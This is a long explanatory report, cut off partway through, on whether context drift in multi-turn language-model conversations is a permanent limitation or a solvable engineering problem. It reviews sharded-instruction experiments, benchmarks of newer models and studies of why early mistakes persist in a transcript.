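# Is Context Drift in Language-Model Dialogue Permanent or an Engineering Problem?

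## What is context drift, and what exactly is in dispute?

Context drift is the gradual departure of a language model's replies from the goal and constraints set earlier in the conversation. Large language models are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and companies turn them into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user might ask a chatbot for short answers and get them for a while, but then the answers get longer. Or a programmer tells a coding assistant to leave one file alone, and an hour later it edits that file. The usual fix is to repeat the instruction.

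People disagree about whether models will always need that cure. Some writers hold that drift follows from what language models are, so a person will always have to correct them. Others hold that it is a fault that training and better software are removing. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "drift" refers to several different faults, and partly because the claim that people will always be needed combines three separate claims.

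### How a chat model holds a conversation

A chat model keeps no state between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers who build on Claude to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as independent and stateless. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, but each reply still depends on the same transcript, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input every time.

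A model's context is the text it reads before writing a reply, including its own earlier replies. Software measures context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. OpenAI also counts the reply towards this limit. The context often begins with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, because a developer can write them. The model has no separate record to check them against, so any earlier reply attributed to it in the transcript functions as its own.

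It then writes one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

In practice, the same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which an open model answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers diverged because a server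 processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which varies with the load, affects the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. Once the engineers rewrote the routines to keep that order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of the serving software SGLang extended this to temperatures above 0 by letting users fix the random seed of each request, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

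Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so small differences can grow, especially in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software issues. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

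### Drift, divergence and re-anchoring

Suppose a user is planning a dinner for six and writes in the first message that one guest is allergic to nuts, so nothing on the menu may contain them. The model suggests a nut-free soup. Over the next few turns (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply), they settle the main course, the wine and the budget. In the seventh turn, the user asks for "something more festive" for dessert, and the model proposes an almond tart. "Remember that one guest can't eat nuts," the user writes. The model apologises and offers a lemon tart.

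The user's reminder is an example of re-anchoring, which means giving the model the goal, constraints or facts again so that it returns to them. This is human re-anchoring because a person did it, but software can do it too. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark that measures persona changes in long coding sessions, includes an automatic version. At a chosen point, the software inserts a message "restating the original goal of this session, verbatim", followed by the reply "Understood.", which the researchers wrote for the model. The effect on the model's persona faded as the session went on, whereas the effect of a different message, which also demonstrated the wanted format, held up well. Software re-anchoring is therefore easy to build, but restating the goal alone may not have a lasting effect.

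When a model fails to act on something it was told earlier, such as the allergy, it can usually still state it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, let the conversation run for up to twelve turns, and then copied the history into two branches. In one branch the model got its next task, and in the other it had to restate the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had broken. Excluding one model that did much worse than the rest, the figure is 84.4%.

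The same experiment gives reason to be cautious about calling drift "gradual". Averaged over the seven models, the share of replies that met both the rule and the current request hardly declined, from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth. A model that breaks a rule one time in ten throughout a conversation will sometimes break it late, so a single late lapse is weak evidence of drift. Zhu and Yuan also treat a constraint as binding only until the user changes or withdraws it, so a departure from the first message isn't always a lapse. If the allergic guest cancels, for example, the model can suggest the almond tart.

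To measure drift, researchers speak of output divergence, and they mean one of two things by it. In the first sense it is the distance of the replies from what the goal calls for. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compute this at each turn *t* as

*D*ₜ = KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ) = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) log [*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)]

where *q*ₜ(*y*) is the probability that the tested model gives to a continuation *y*, and *p*ₜ(*y*) is the probability that a reference model gives to it. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part. The reference was GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in front of it, so strictly the number is the distance from another model's version of staying on task. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge this and check the results against a separate model's ratings.

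In the second sense, output divergence is the spread of results when someone runs the same conversation again. This spread can be unrelated to how far the results are from the goal. When a dessert must be nut-free, a model that proposes almond tart in all 100 runs has no spread but is wrong every time, while one that proposes 100 different nut-free desserts has a large spread and does no harm. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks ten times each and found something close to the harmless case. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched word for word. Failure was associated with variation in which tools the agent called and in what order, but not with variation in details such as search terms and date formats. Engineering that makes a model repeatable therefore doesn't resolve the question of drift from the goal.

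### Three claims in one

The strong claim is that better engineering will not remove the need for human re-anchoring. The argument is that the user's purpose reaches the model only as text in a transcript, which fills up with the model's own replies, and those replies influence later ones. If the model checks its work, it uses the same machinery that produced the mistake. A better model might drift later or less visibly, but someone who knows the goal independently of the transcript, as the user does, would still have to notice.

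For this to be right, three things must hold:

1. Drift persists as models improve.
2. Its correction must come from outside the conversation.
3. The source of the correction must be a person.

Whether drift persists and whether a person must correct it are separate questions. Drift might persist, but the model could catch it unaided by rereading the first message before each reply. Or the correction might have to come from outside the model, but from a program that scans the ingredient list for allergens, so nobody would need to watch. Even if drift disappeared, the user could still be needed, because a model that followed the whole transcript perfectly could still lack information the user never wrote down.

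"Outside" can have two meanings here. In the loose sense, any program that steps in between replies is outside the conversation, even if it only pastes the first message in again. In the strict sense, the correction must carry information that the transcript lacks, which the pasted message does not. An engineer can easily accept claim 2 in the loose sense, but the argument for a person depends mostly on the strict one.

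### Where drift could come from

Whether drift will last depends on its cause, and the almond tart has at least four possible explanations, which all look the same to the user. The user may have thought of the allergy but never typed it. The first message may have counted for too little in the model's calculations after so much other text. Training may have taught the model to please whoever wrote the latest message. Or the app may have cut the first turn to save space.

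A cause of drift is structural if it follows from the task or from the whole class of systems, so that drift survives better training and better software. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) uses "structural drift" for whatever drift remains under idealized conditions, but it idealizes only the user. It draws on a simulation in which a perfectly rational user, free of moods and vague wishes, can still come to believe something false. That would show that the user's failings are not the whole cause. To show that drift is permanent, one would have to idealize the model and its software too, and still find drift.

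Missing information is the clearest candidate for a structural cause, because it is a feature of the task. No training can tell a model about an allergy that nobody mentioned. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes the typical situation, in which each turn reveals only part of the user's goal and a later part may contradict what the model has already assumed. Yagubyan's tasks included four deliberately vague requests, such as help in preparing for tomorrow's meetings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' consistency in the details of their tool calls averaged 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the clearly specified ones. Differences between models on this measure were not statistically significant. Four tasks is a small sample, but the direction is plausible. A model can ask for missing information, though it is a separate question whether only the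 user has it.

The architecture is a harder case. Nearly all current chat models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when producing each new one. The attention weights add up to one, so an instruction of fixed length competes with more text as the conversation grows. Kenneth Li, in The Gradient's *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* (2024), called drift "inevitable" in a Transformer chatbot, but limited the claim to the prompting scheme of the time. He was summarising work with colleagues on two models that are now old, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. The resulting paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), calls its mathematical account idealized, offers a technique that reduces drift, and suggests changing the architecture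 or training as a next step. The architecture would make drift structural only if the argument applied to the whole class of systems and the surrounding software could not compensate.

Training and software don't meet that standard, even when the problems they cause are stubborn. Li's essay points out that the original method of training chatbots on human feedback rewarded one reply at a time, with no planning across turns. That is a good reason to expect drift, but developers can change what they reward. The harness, meaning the software around a model that manages its context, memory, tools and checks, is even easier to change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a typical case. A coding agent misreads a requirement and starts to build. Three turns later the user corrects it. The correction enters the transcript, but the plan, the choice of files and the half-finished code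 still reflect the misreading. By then the task is spread across the first request, later qualifications, rejected proposals and the model's own summaries. The recommended remedy is to write out the current specification and start again from that.

### The two camps

In September 2026, the technology site VentureBeat published a guest article presenting a practitioner's version of the structural view. In *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026), a consultant in enterprise data management, describes a hypothetical agent that checks company records for days and, on day nine, stops applying a rule from its system prompt. Nothing crashes, and the company finds out weeks later in an audit. Anand calls this "not a one-off bug" but a failure of architecture, which larger context windows and document retrieval only postpone. The article is opinion and reports no measurements.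 It also conflates two causes. It first attributes the failure to rules dropping out of the agent's memory entirely, which is a harness problem, and a few paragraphs later to attention spread too thin over a long text, which is an architectural one.

Anand recommends a rule engine rather than a person. The engine is ordinary deterministic software outside the model that blocks any output that breaks a rule. So the article supports claim 1, that drift persists, and claim 2 in its loose sense, but not claim 3.

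*Corruption Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2026), a post on the software writer Ruslan Tolkachev's blog Explain Analyze, defends all three claims. It argues that the ability to produce plausible new text and the tendency to produce plausible wrong text are the same. In Tolkachev's view, a second model set to check the first will approve its errors because both learned from the same kind of data, and only an expert in the field, reviewing the work at every checkpoint, can catch them. This too is opinion, although it starts from a benchmark of 19 models, and the benchmark can't establish the post's prediction that the next generation will do no better. The argument about shared training data also doesn't apply to checks that use a compiler or an allergen list. Tolkachev still wants a person involved, on the grounds that the rules that matter are often unwritten and only the expert knows them.

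The engineering camp accepts that models drift. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the failure as a matter of how to organise the work. Dongre and colleagues argue from measurements that drift settles at a bounded level, which reminders can lower. People in this camp could adopt Anand's rule engine without accepting the diagnosis behind it. The engine would work well for a request like "no nuts", which a programmer can turn into a check on ingredients, but "something more festive" is much harder to turn into a check.

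## How much do models lose when a task is spread over several turns, and has the loss shrunk?

The claim that drift persists as models improve is the easiest of the three to test. In the best-known experiment, researchers give a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns, and compare the scores. The 15 models tested in 2025 scored 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. The best newer models lose less, but most still lose a good deal, and estimates of how much the gap has narrowed depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

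Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment at Microsoft and Salesforce and reported it in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In April 2026, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its two Outstanding Paper awards. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the committee discussed the age of the tested models but considered the conclusions still relevant to the best models.

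### One instruction in pieces

The researchers began with instructions that already had an accepted way to mark the answer. One is an arithmetic problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60?

They cut this into five pieces, which they call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the fight. The others give one fact each: he is going to fight his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard always gives the overall aim, and together the shards contain everything in the original.

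In a sharded conversation, the model gets at most one shard per turn. Suppose it has every fact except that the snowballs melt, and it answers that Jay needs three hours to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour. A later turn adds that eight melt every hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. To get this right, the model has to abandon its first answer and redo the calculation with all the facts.

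GPT-4o proposed the cuts, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand, which took about three hours per 100 instructions. They prepared around 600 instructions for six tasks. Four of the tasks are writing Python functions, writing database queries, solving arithmetic problems, and issuing commands to other programs, such as telling a music app to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift. Answers to these score 100 if right and 0 if wrong. Answers to the other two tasks, writing a caption for a table and summarising a set of documents with citations, can score anywhere from 0 to 100.

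A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the shards, and at each turn it chose the one that best fitted the conversation and reworded it lightly. If the tested model asked whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user could reply with the shard about melting. GPT-4o-mini also detected answers in the tested model's replies and extracted them for marking. The conversation ended with the first correct answer or when the shards ran out. Nobody told the tested models that the request would come in pieces. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that such a hint raised scores by only about 1%.

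Each instruction ran under three conditions. FULL gives the original instruction in a single message, SHARDED gives it in pieces (shards) over several turns, and CONCAT gives all the shards in a single message as a bulleted list. CONCAT is a control for the possibility that cutting up and rewording an instruction removes information a model needs, which would make it fail in SHARDED regardless of the number of turns. If a model succeeds in CONCAT but regularly fails in SHARDED, the shards contain enough information and the problem lies in how that information arrived.

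### What the 15 models lost

The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best available at the time. Running each instruction ten times under each condition produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on every task. Scores in CONCAT averaged 95.1% of those in FULL, so lost information explains little of the drop. For the smallest models the figure was between 86% and 92%, which suggests that rewording alone hurts their performance more. Laban and colleagues report an overall fall from about 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of 28%. The 39% figure differs because it is the average of each model's relative loss on each task.

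Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show how uneven the loss was:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other programs | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Other models were weak on different tasks. Cohere's Command A, for instance, scored 72.0 on commands to other programs, while Gemini scored 36.3. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones, partly because weak models started from lower scores. The two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

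None of the tasks needed more than 20,000 tokens of context, and most fit into 8,000, so the models weren't exceeding their context windows.

Multiple turns alone didn't cause the loss either. In a seventh task, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model's performance dropped. A model can translate two sentences without revising the earlier ones, whereas the fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The researchers expect losses mainly in tasks where the model has to produce something fairly complex and each new piece of information affects all of it. They attribute much of the loss to models relying too heavily on their own early answers.

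The number of shards mattered less than one might expect. The researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight shards, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much worse with two. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs was 19 points with the whole instruction in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. But these instructions were unusually complicated, because the researchers only picked ones they could split into eight shards. A model given half of such an instruction still has a lot to guess. Models might do better when a simple request is split over two turns.

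### A wider spread of results

Because each instruction ran ten times under each condition, the researchers could separate how good a model can be from how much its results vary. For the scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ of one instruction, they compute

*P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*

*A* = 90th percentile of *S*

*U* = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

*P* is the average score. *A* is the aptitude, the score the model reaches in its best tenth of runs. *U* is the unreliability, the gap between the best and worst tenths, which measures output divergence as spread. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction were typically about 50 points apart.

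Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and only slightly less able. This is encouraging in one respect, because it means the models could often still produce the right answer. But the metrics tend to produce this result when answers are scored only as right or wrong, as they are on four of the six tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten FULL runs but only six of ten SHARDED runs. Its average falls by 40 points and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. On these tasks, nearly any partial failure counts as unreliability, and aptitude hardly changes until successes become rare.

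Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversations than in single messages. In FULL, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In SHARDED, it was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, and GPT-4o-mini's was 30.5. Laban and colleagues explain that a single different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

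The engineering that makes models fully repeatable at temperature 0 could presumably remove this remaining spread, at least if the user always writes the same thing. But a model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, as in the almond tart example.

### A user who never objects

Unlike a person, the simulated user never changes its mind, misunderstands a reply or gives up in frustration, and by the last turn it has always supplied everything the model needs. Laban and colleagues therefore call the experiment a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue, and they think it most likely understates how often models get lost in real use.

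That isn't certain, because the simulated user also never objects. A person who reads "three hours" can reply "you forgot that they melt", but the simulated user just passes on the next shard or stops when none are left. The experiment leaves out human re-anchoring, so it measures how badly models do when nobody corrects them. This is useful for deciding whether drift exists but little help in estimating how often a conversation with an attentive person ends well.

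The scoring reduces the measured loss, because in SHARDED a model can answer after every shard and gets credit for its best attempt, while in FULL it has only one attempt. But few people reveal their request one small fact at a time, so the design may also overstate the loss in ordinary use. The researchers also read several hundred conversations and found simulator errors in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

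The papers disagree about how the shards were ordered. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* objects that Laban and colleagues shuffled them at random, so that a user might modify a variable before defining it, and it repeats the test with the shards in a logical order. The conference version of the original paper says the simulated user picked whichever shard suited the conversation. *Intent Mismatch* also drops captions and summaries, saying that models often score very low on them even in a single message and that the scores are noisy. The table above shows such low scores for summaries, where Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reached only about 31 even if the conversation had caused no loss.

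### Newer models on the same test

Laban and colleagues later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. It shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban still suspects that losses are worse in real use, particularly when users change their minds halfway through.

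The improvement from 39% to 33% may be smaller than it looks. According to The Decoder, the rerun compared SHARDED with CONCAT, while the original 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. CONCAT scores were about 5% lower than FULL scores, so the original loss against CONCAT was roughly 36%. If The Decoder has the baseline right, the loss fell from roughly 36% to 33%. The two averages also cover different sets of models, so part of the change could reflect which models the researchers chose.

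A cleaner comparison would put old and new models through the same procedure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this in September 2026 with 627 instructions from the same six tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between FULL and SHARDED was:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
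| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The gap for GPT-5.6 Luna is 29% smaller than the gap for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, which are also newer than GPT-4o, lost more than it did. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the task and the model, and that a high score on single messages doesn't guarantee good performance in a conversation.

Laban and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in the original experiment, so we can see how much the procedure matters. Averaged over the six tasks, its score fell from 73.0 in FULL to 44.6 in SHARDED, a loss of 28.4 points, whereas Li and colleagues measured a loss of 19.3. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, limited replies to 1,000 tokens and marked only the last answer, while Laban and colleagues used temperature 1 and marked the best answer. Marking the best answer should have made the original loss smaller, so the reason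 for the difference isn't obvious. The nine-point difference between the two GPT-4o results is larger than the 5.6 points that separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.6 Luna, so comparing figures from different studies is almost useless for measuring progress.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations in which the user clarifies, rejects or revises something with single messages that contain the same final request. Frontier models did worse in the conversations, and the loss persisted or grew in longer ones. This supports Laban's suspicion that users who change their minds cause problems for models, though not necessarily that they cause more problems than users who leave things out.

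There is some evidence that developers could close the gap if they tried. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way for models to train themselves to handle sharded conversations. Before the training, the models lost at least 31% in SHARDED. Afterwards they had recovered 75% to 100% of the difference between CONCAT and SHARDED, though the smallest model got worse at single messages. The training targeted this kind of test, so it may do less for other forms of drift. But it started from existing models and gave them no extra information about the task, which is hard to reconcile with the loss being inherent to language models.

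### How much of the loss is due to rewording

In the original experiment, CONCAT scores were close to FULL scores, so nearly all the loss came from spreading the information over turns. This isn't true in every setting. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same three conditions to 750 trivia-style questions that require several facts, such as which film fits a chain of clues. One clue reads "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". They tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with and without retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents at each turn and adds what it finds to the context.

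Without retrieval, the average score fell from 23.0 in FULL to 19.0 in SHARDED, a relative loss of 17%. The score measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. Rewording the question as a list of clues (CONCAT) accounted for 2.5 points of the drop, and spreading the clues over several turns accounted for the other 1.5.

With retrieval, the relative loss was 11.7% when the software searched with everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. When it searched with everything, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered the average score across the seven retrieval methods by about 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several turns raised it by about 0.6. A list of clues makes a poor search query, and searching again at every turn gives the software more chances to find the right passage.

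Spreading the task over several turns did hurt performance. Handa and Azad also compared pairs of conversations, one FULL and one SHARDED, in which the search had found every passage the model needed. The sharded ones still scored 11.6 points lower. So the models had trouble combining evidence that arrived in stages, and the repeated searches hid this in the average.

The spread of results grew here too. With retrieval, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Individual models again differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions, but its average fell by 5.4 points. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

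### Scores that fall or rise for other reasons

Many tests of conversation have no single-message version of the same task, which makes it easy to mistake something else for drift. Munnangi and Savage (2026) checked for this in *ThReadMed-QA*, a medical benchmark built from real exchanges on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients' questions. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 exchanges in order, with each model seeing its own earlier replies, and had GPT-4o grade every reply against the physician's.

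GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled. Because the patients were real rather than simulated, this looks like strong evidence that models drift in ordinary use.

Munnangi and Savage then replaced each model's earlier replies with the physician's, which should have raised scores if the models had been led astray by their own mistakes. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points. The researchers conclude that most of the decline happened because patients' follow-up questions are harder than their first ones. The replacement also removed any mismatch between the models' replies and the patients' follow-ups, which were written in response to a physician,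 so such a mismatch is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

The same study found that a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer as after a correct one. Munnangi and Savage describe this as errors cascading through a conversation. But some patients' problems are harder than others, so wrong answers would cluster in the same exchanges even if no mistake caused another.

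*ToolTurns* (November 2026) tested agents that use tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, and the whole drop came at the first follow-up. *ToolTurns* warns that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation itself. The model that graded the replies couldn't see the tool results from earlier requests, so it might not have known where the agent got its information.

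Rising scores can mislead in the same way. Scale AI's MultiChallenge benchmark tests four skills: following an instruction given earlier, remembering what the user said, staying consistent with previous replies, and revising a piece of work over several versions. For each conversation, a human annotator writes a yes-or-no question about the final reply, and another model answers it. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, published these scores in March 2026:

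| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.41 |
| GPT-5 | 63.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.97 |

Google's models improved most, nearly doubling their score from the earliest generation tested to the latest, and Anthropic's improved least. OpenAI's made large gains, but GPT-5.1 scored only 0.22 points higher than GPT-5, and Gupta and Siegel wonder whether a score of 66 might be a soft ceiling for current methods. Two consecutive releases from one company are weak evidence for a ceiling, and several newer generations of models have appeared since.

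Models improved most at remembering what the user said, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.96%, and at following earlier instructions. Revising work over several versions remained the hardest skill, with an average of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. This fits the snowball problem, in which models have difficulty replacing an answer they have already given.

MultiChallenge can't show whether models now lose less when a task is spread over several turns, because it has no single-message version to compare with. A model that is better at everything will also do better in long conversations. The March update also changed the grading model and revised 54 of the tasks, so scores from before and after it aren't comparable.

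*UserSWE* (October 2026) tests the most recent models on coding tasks in which a user interacts with the agent for up to eight turns. By the eighth turn, the four leading agents had each completed between 76.4% and 81.9% of the tasks. Single-turn results were a poor guide to which agent would lead at the end of a conversation. GPT-6-Astra was last of the four through the third turn but first by the eighth. Claude Fable 5.1 completed the most tasks within the first turn. It also led on a separate set of 42 single-turn tasks, completing 78.6%, while Claude Opus 5 came second with 64.3%.

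In *UserSWE*, additional turns mostly give the agent more chances to finish the job. This makes it closer to real work than a test in which the user never reacts. But it doesn't measure how many tasks the agents would have completed if the first message had contained everything, so its results can't be compared with the 39% or the 33%.

### Remembering is easier than revising

Some recent models are quite stable when they only have to use something from earlier in the conversation. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted six charts and screenshots in a session with an AI assistant, padded it with unrelated turns, and asked the same questions at different depths. The model got credit only if it answered correctly and named the right source.

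GPT-5 managed this 85.7% of the time at a depth of about 23,000 tokens and 82.8% at about 80,000, a relative decline of 3.4%. It later answered correctly 94% of the questions it had got right at the start. After the software replaced the older history with a summary (compaction), GPT-5 scored 84.8%. It had help from a tool for looking up saved material, which it used in a quarter of cases after compaction. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined by 11.8% over the same range of depths, and the five models with openly available weights declined by between 43% and 100%.

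*MIRAGE* is a narrow test, with only six planted items and no questions that require the model to change an earlier answer. It shows that at least one model could reliably find old information at several times the depth of most conversations in the original sharded experiment. GPT-5 was stable on this test, but it could still lose a lot of performance on sharded tasks, where the information is recent but the model has to rethink how it has used it.

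Recent models also differ greatly in how well they follow standing rules. Zhu and Yuan extended 40 of their twelve-turn conversations to fifty turns for the three models whose results were furthest apart. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% to 95%, GPT-5.4 from 96% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 54% to 32.5%. The differences between these models are far larger than any improvement researchers have measured from one generation of models to the next.

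### Is the loss going away?

The evidence suggests that the loss on sharded tasks is shrinking slowly and unevenly. It shrank in both the rerun by Laban and colleagues and the comparison by Li and colleagues, which ran old and new models in the same way, but the decline was not steep in either. If the loss kept falling by three to six percentage points from one set of models to the next, as it did in the rerun, it would last for many more generations.

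There is little reason to expect that pace to stay constant, however. DeepSeek V3.2 did not lose less than GPT-4o, and strong models in the original experiment did not lose a smaller share than weak ones, so the loss does not seem to shrink automatically as models get better. It looks more like a fault that goes away only when developers work on it. The large gains on Python would fit this explanation, since coding assistants are a major commercial product, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

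These results are compatible with drift being structural, since the loss could still level off above zero. The sharded tests show no such floor, but they cover too few generations of models to rule one out. Gemma's loss of 0.7 points on trivia questions and the 75% to 100% recovery in *Found in Conversation* suggest that any floor for this kind of task is low.

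## Why does an early mistake stay in the conversation?

An early mistake stays because the model rereads it before every later reply, and nothing in the transcript marks it as a guess. When researchers remove or correct a model's earlier replies, later ones often improve. Much of the problem seems to be a tendency that training can weaken. But the model still needs access to its earlier replies, because users often refer back to them.

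### How a guess turns into a fact

In the snowball problem, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the fight. Suppose the model, instead of asking how many snowballs he needs, assumes 100 snowballs at 25 an hour and answers "four hours". The user then says that Jay makes 20 an hour. The transcript now contains one fact from the user and the model's own worked solution. The easiest way to continue is to keep that solution and change the rate, which gives five hours. This answer still assumes 100 snowballs, a number the user never mentioned.

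Laban and colleagues examined the logs of their sharded conversations and identified four causes of the loss. Models answer too early, rely too much on their earlier attempts, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write too much.

On the Python and arithmetic tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered in the first turn, which left too little to compare. The difference in scores doesn't prove that waiting helps, because models may wait more often when a problem is obviously incomplete, and those problems could be easier.

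Models' answers seem to get longer over a conversation because the models keep adding to an old answer when they should replace it. In a sharded conversation, where the instruction arrives in pieces, a model's first attempt was usually about as long as its answer to the complete instruction, but later attempts grew, and the last was typically 20% to 300% longer. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 when the whole instruction came at once. Harder problems are unlikely to explain this difference, because models solved fewer problems in sharded conversations, presumably the easier ones.

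The summary task shows which turns a model draws on, because the user adds documents at each turn and the model has to cite them. After two turns, models cited documents from both turns almost equally. After eight turns, 20% of citations pointed to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% for turns two and three. Models also cited documents from the first turn more often than those from the middle turns. This evidence comes from only one task, and the effect was weaker in the better models.

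Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each instruction by how much the model wrote per turn. The shortest fifth scored 40.7 on average and the longest fifth 35.6. The gap was wider on Python tasks, at 55.3 against 42.5, but on commands to other programs the shortest replies did worst. Because they compared runs of the same instruction by the same model, the difficulty of the problem can't explain the gap. Mistakes could still cause the longer replies, since a model that has made a mistake may write more as it tries to fix it. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies do harm because they contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements.

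### What happens when the model's replies are removed

Logs can only show correlation, so a more direct test is to change the transcript and see whether the next reply improves. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from two public chat-log collections. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, replied to the same user messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the same model's reply when it had the full transcript.

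Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best and often beat the full transcript. Keeping only the latest exchange was often about as good. When the models saw all the user's messages but none of their own replies, quality fell modestly, though they stayed on topic about as well. With no history, they did much worse.

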